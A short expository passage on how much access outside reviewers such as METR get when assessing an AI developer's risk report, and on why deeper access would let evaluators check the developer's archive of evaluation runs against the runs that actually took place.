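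Outside reviewers' access has varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August report for METR using only the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with only the report could check the arithmetic of a test that borrows from earlier evaluations, but could not discover that the developer had left results out of the archive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. That access could let an evaluator compare the registered archive with the runs that took place.
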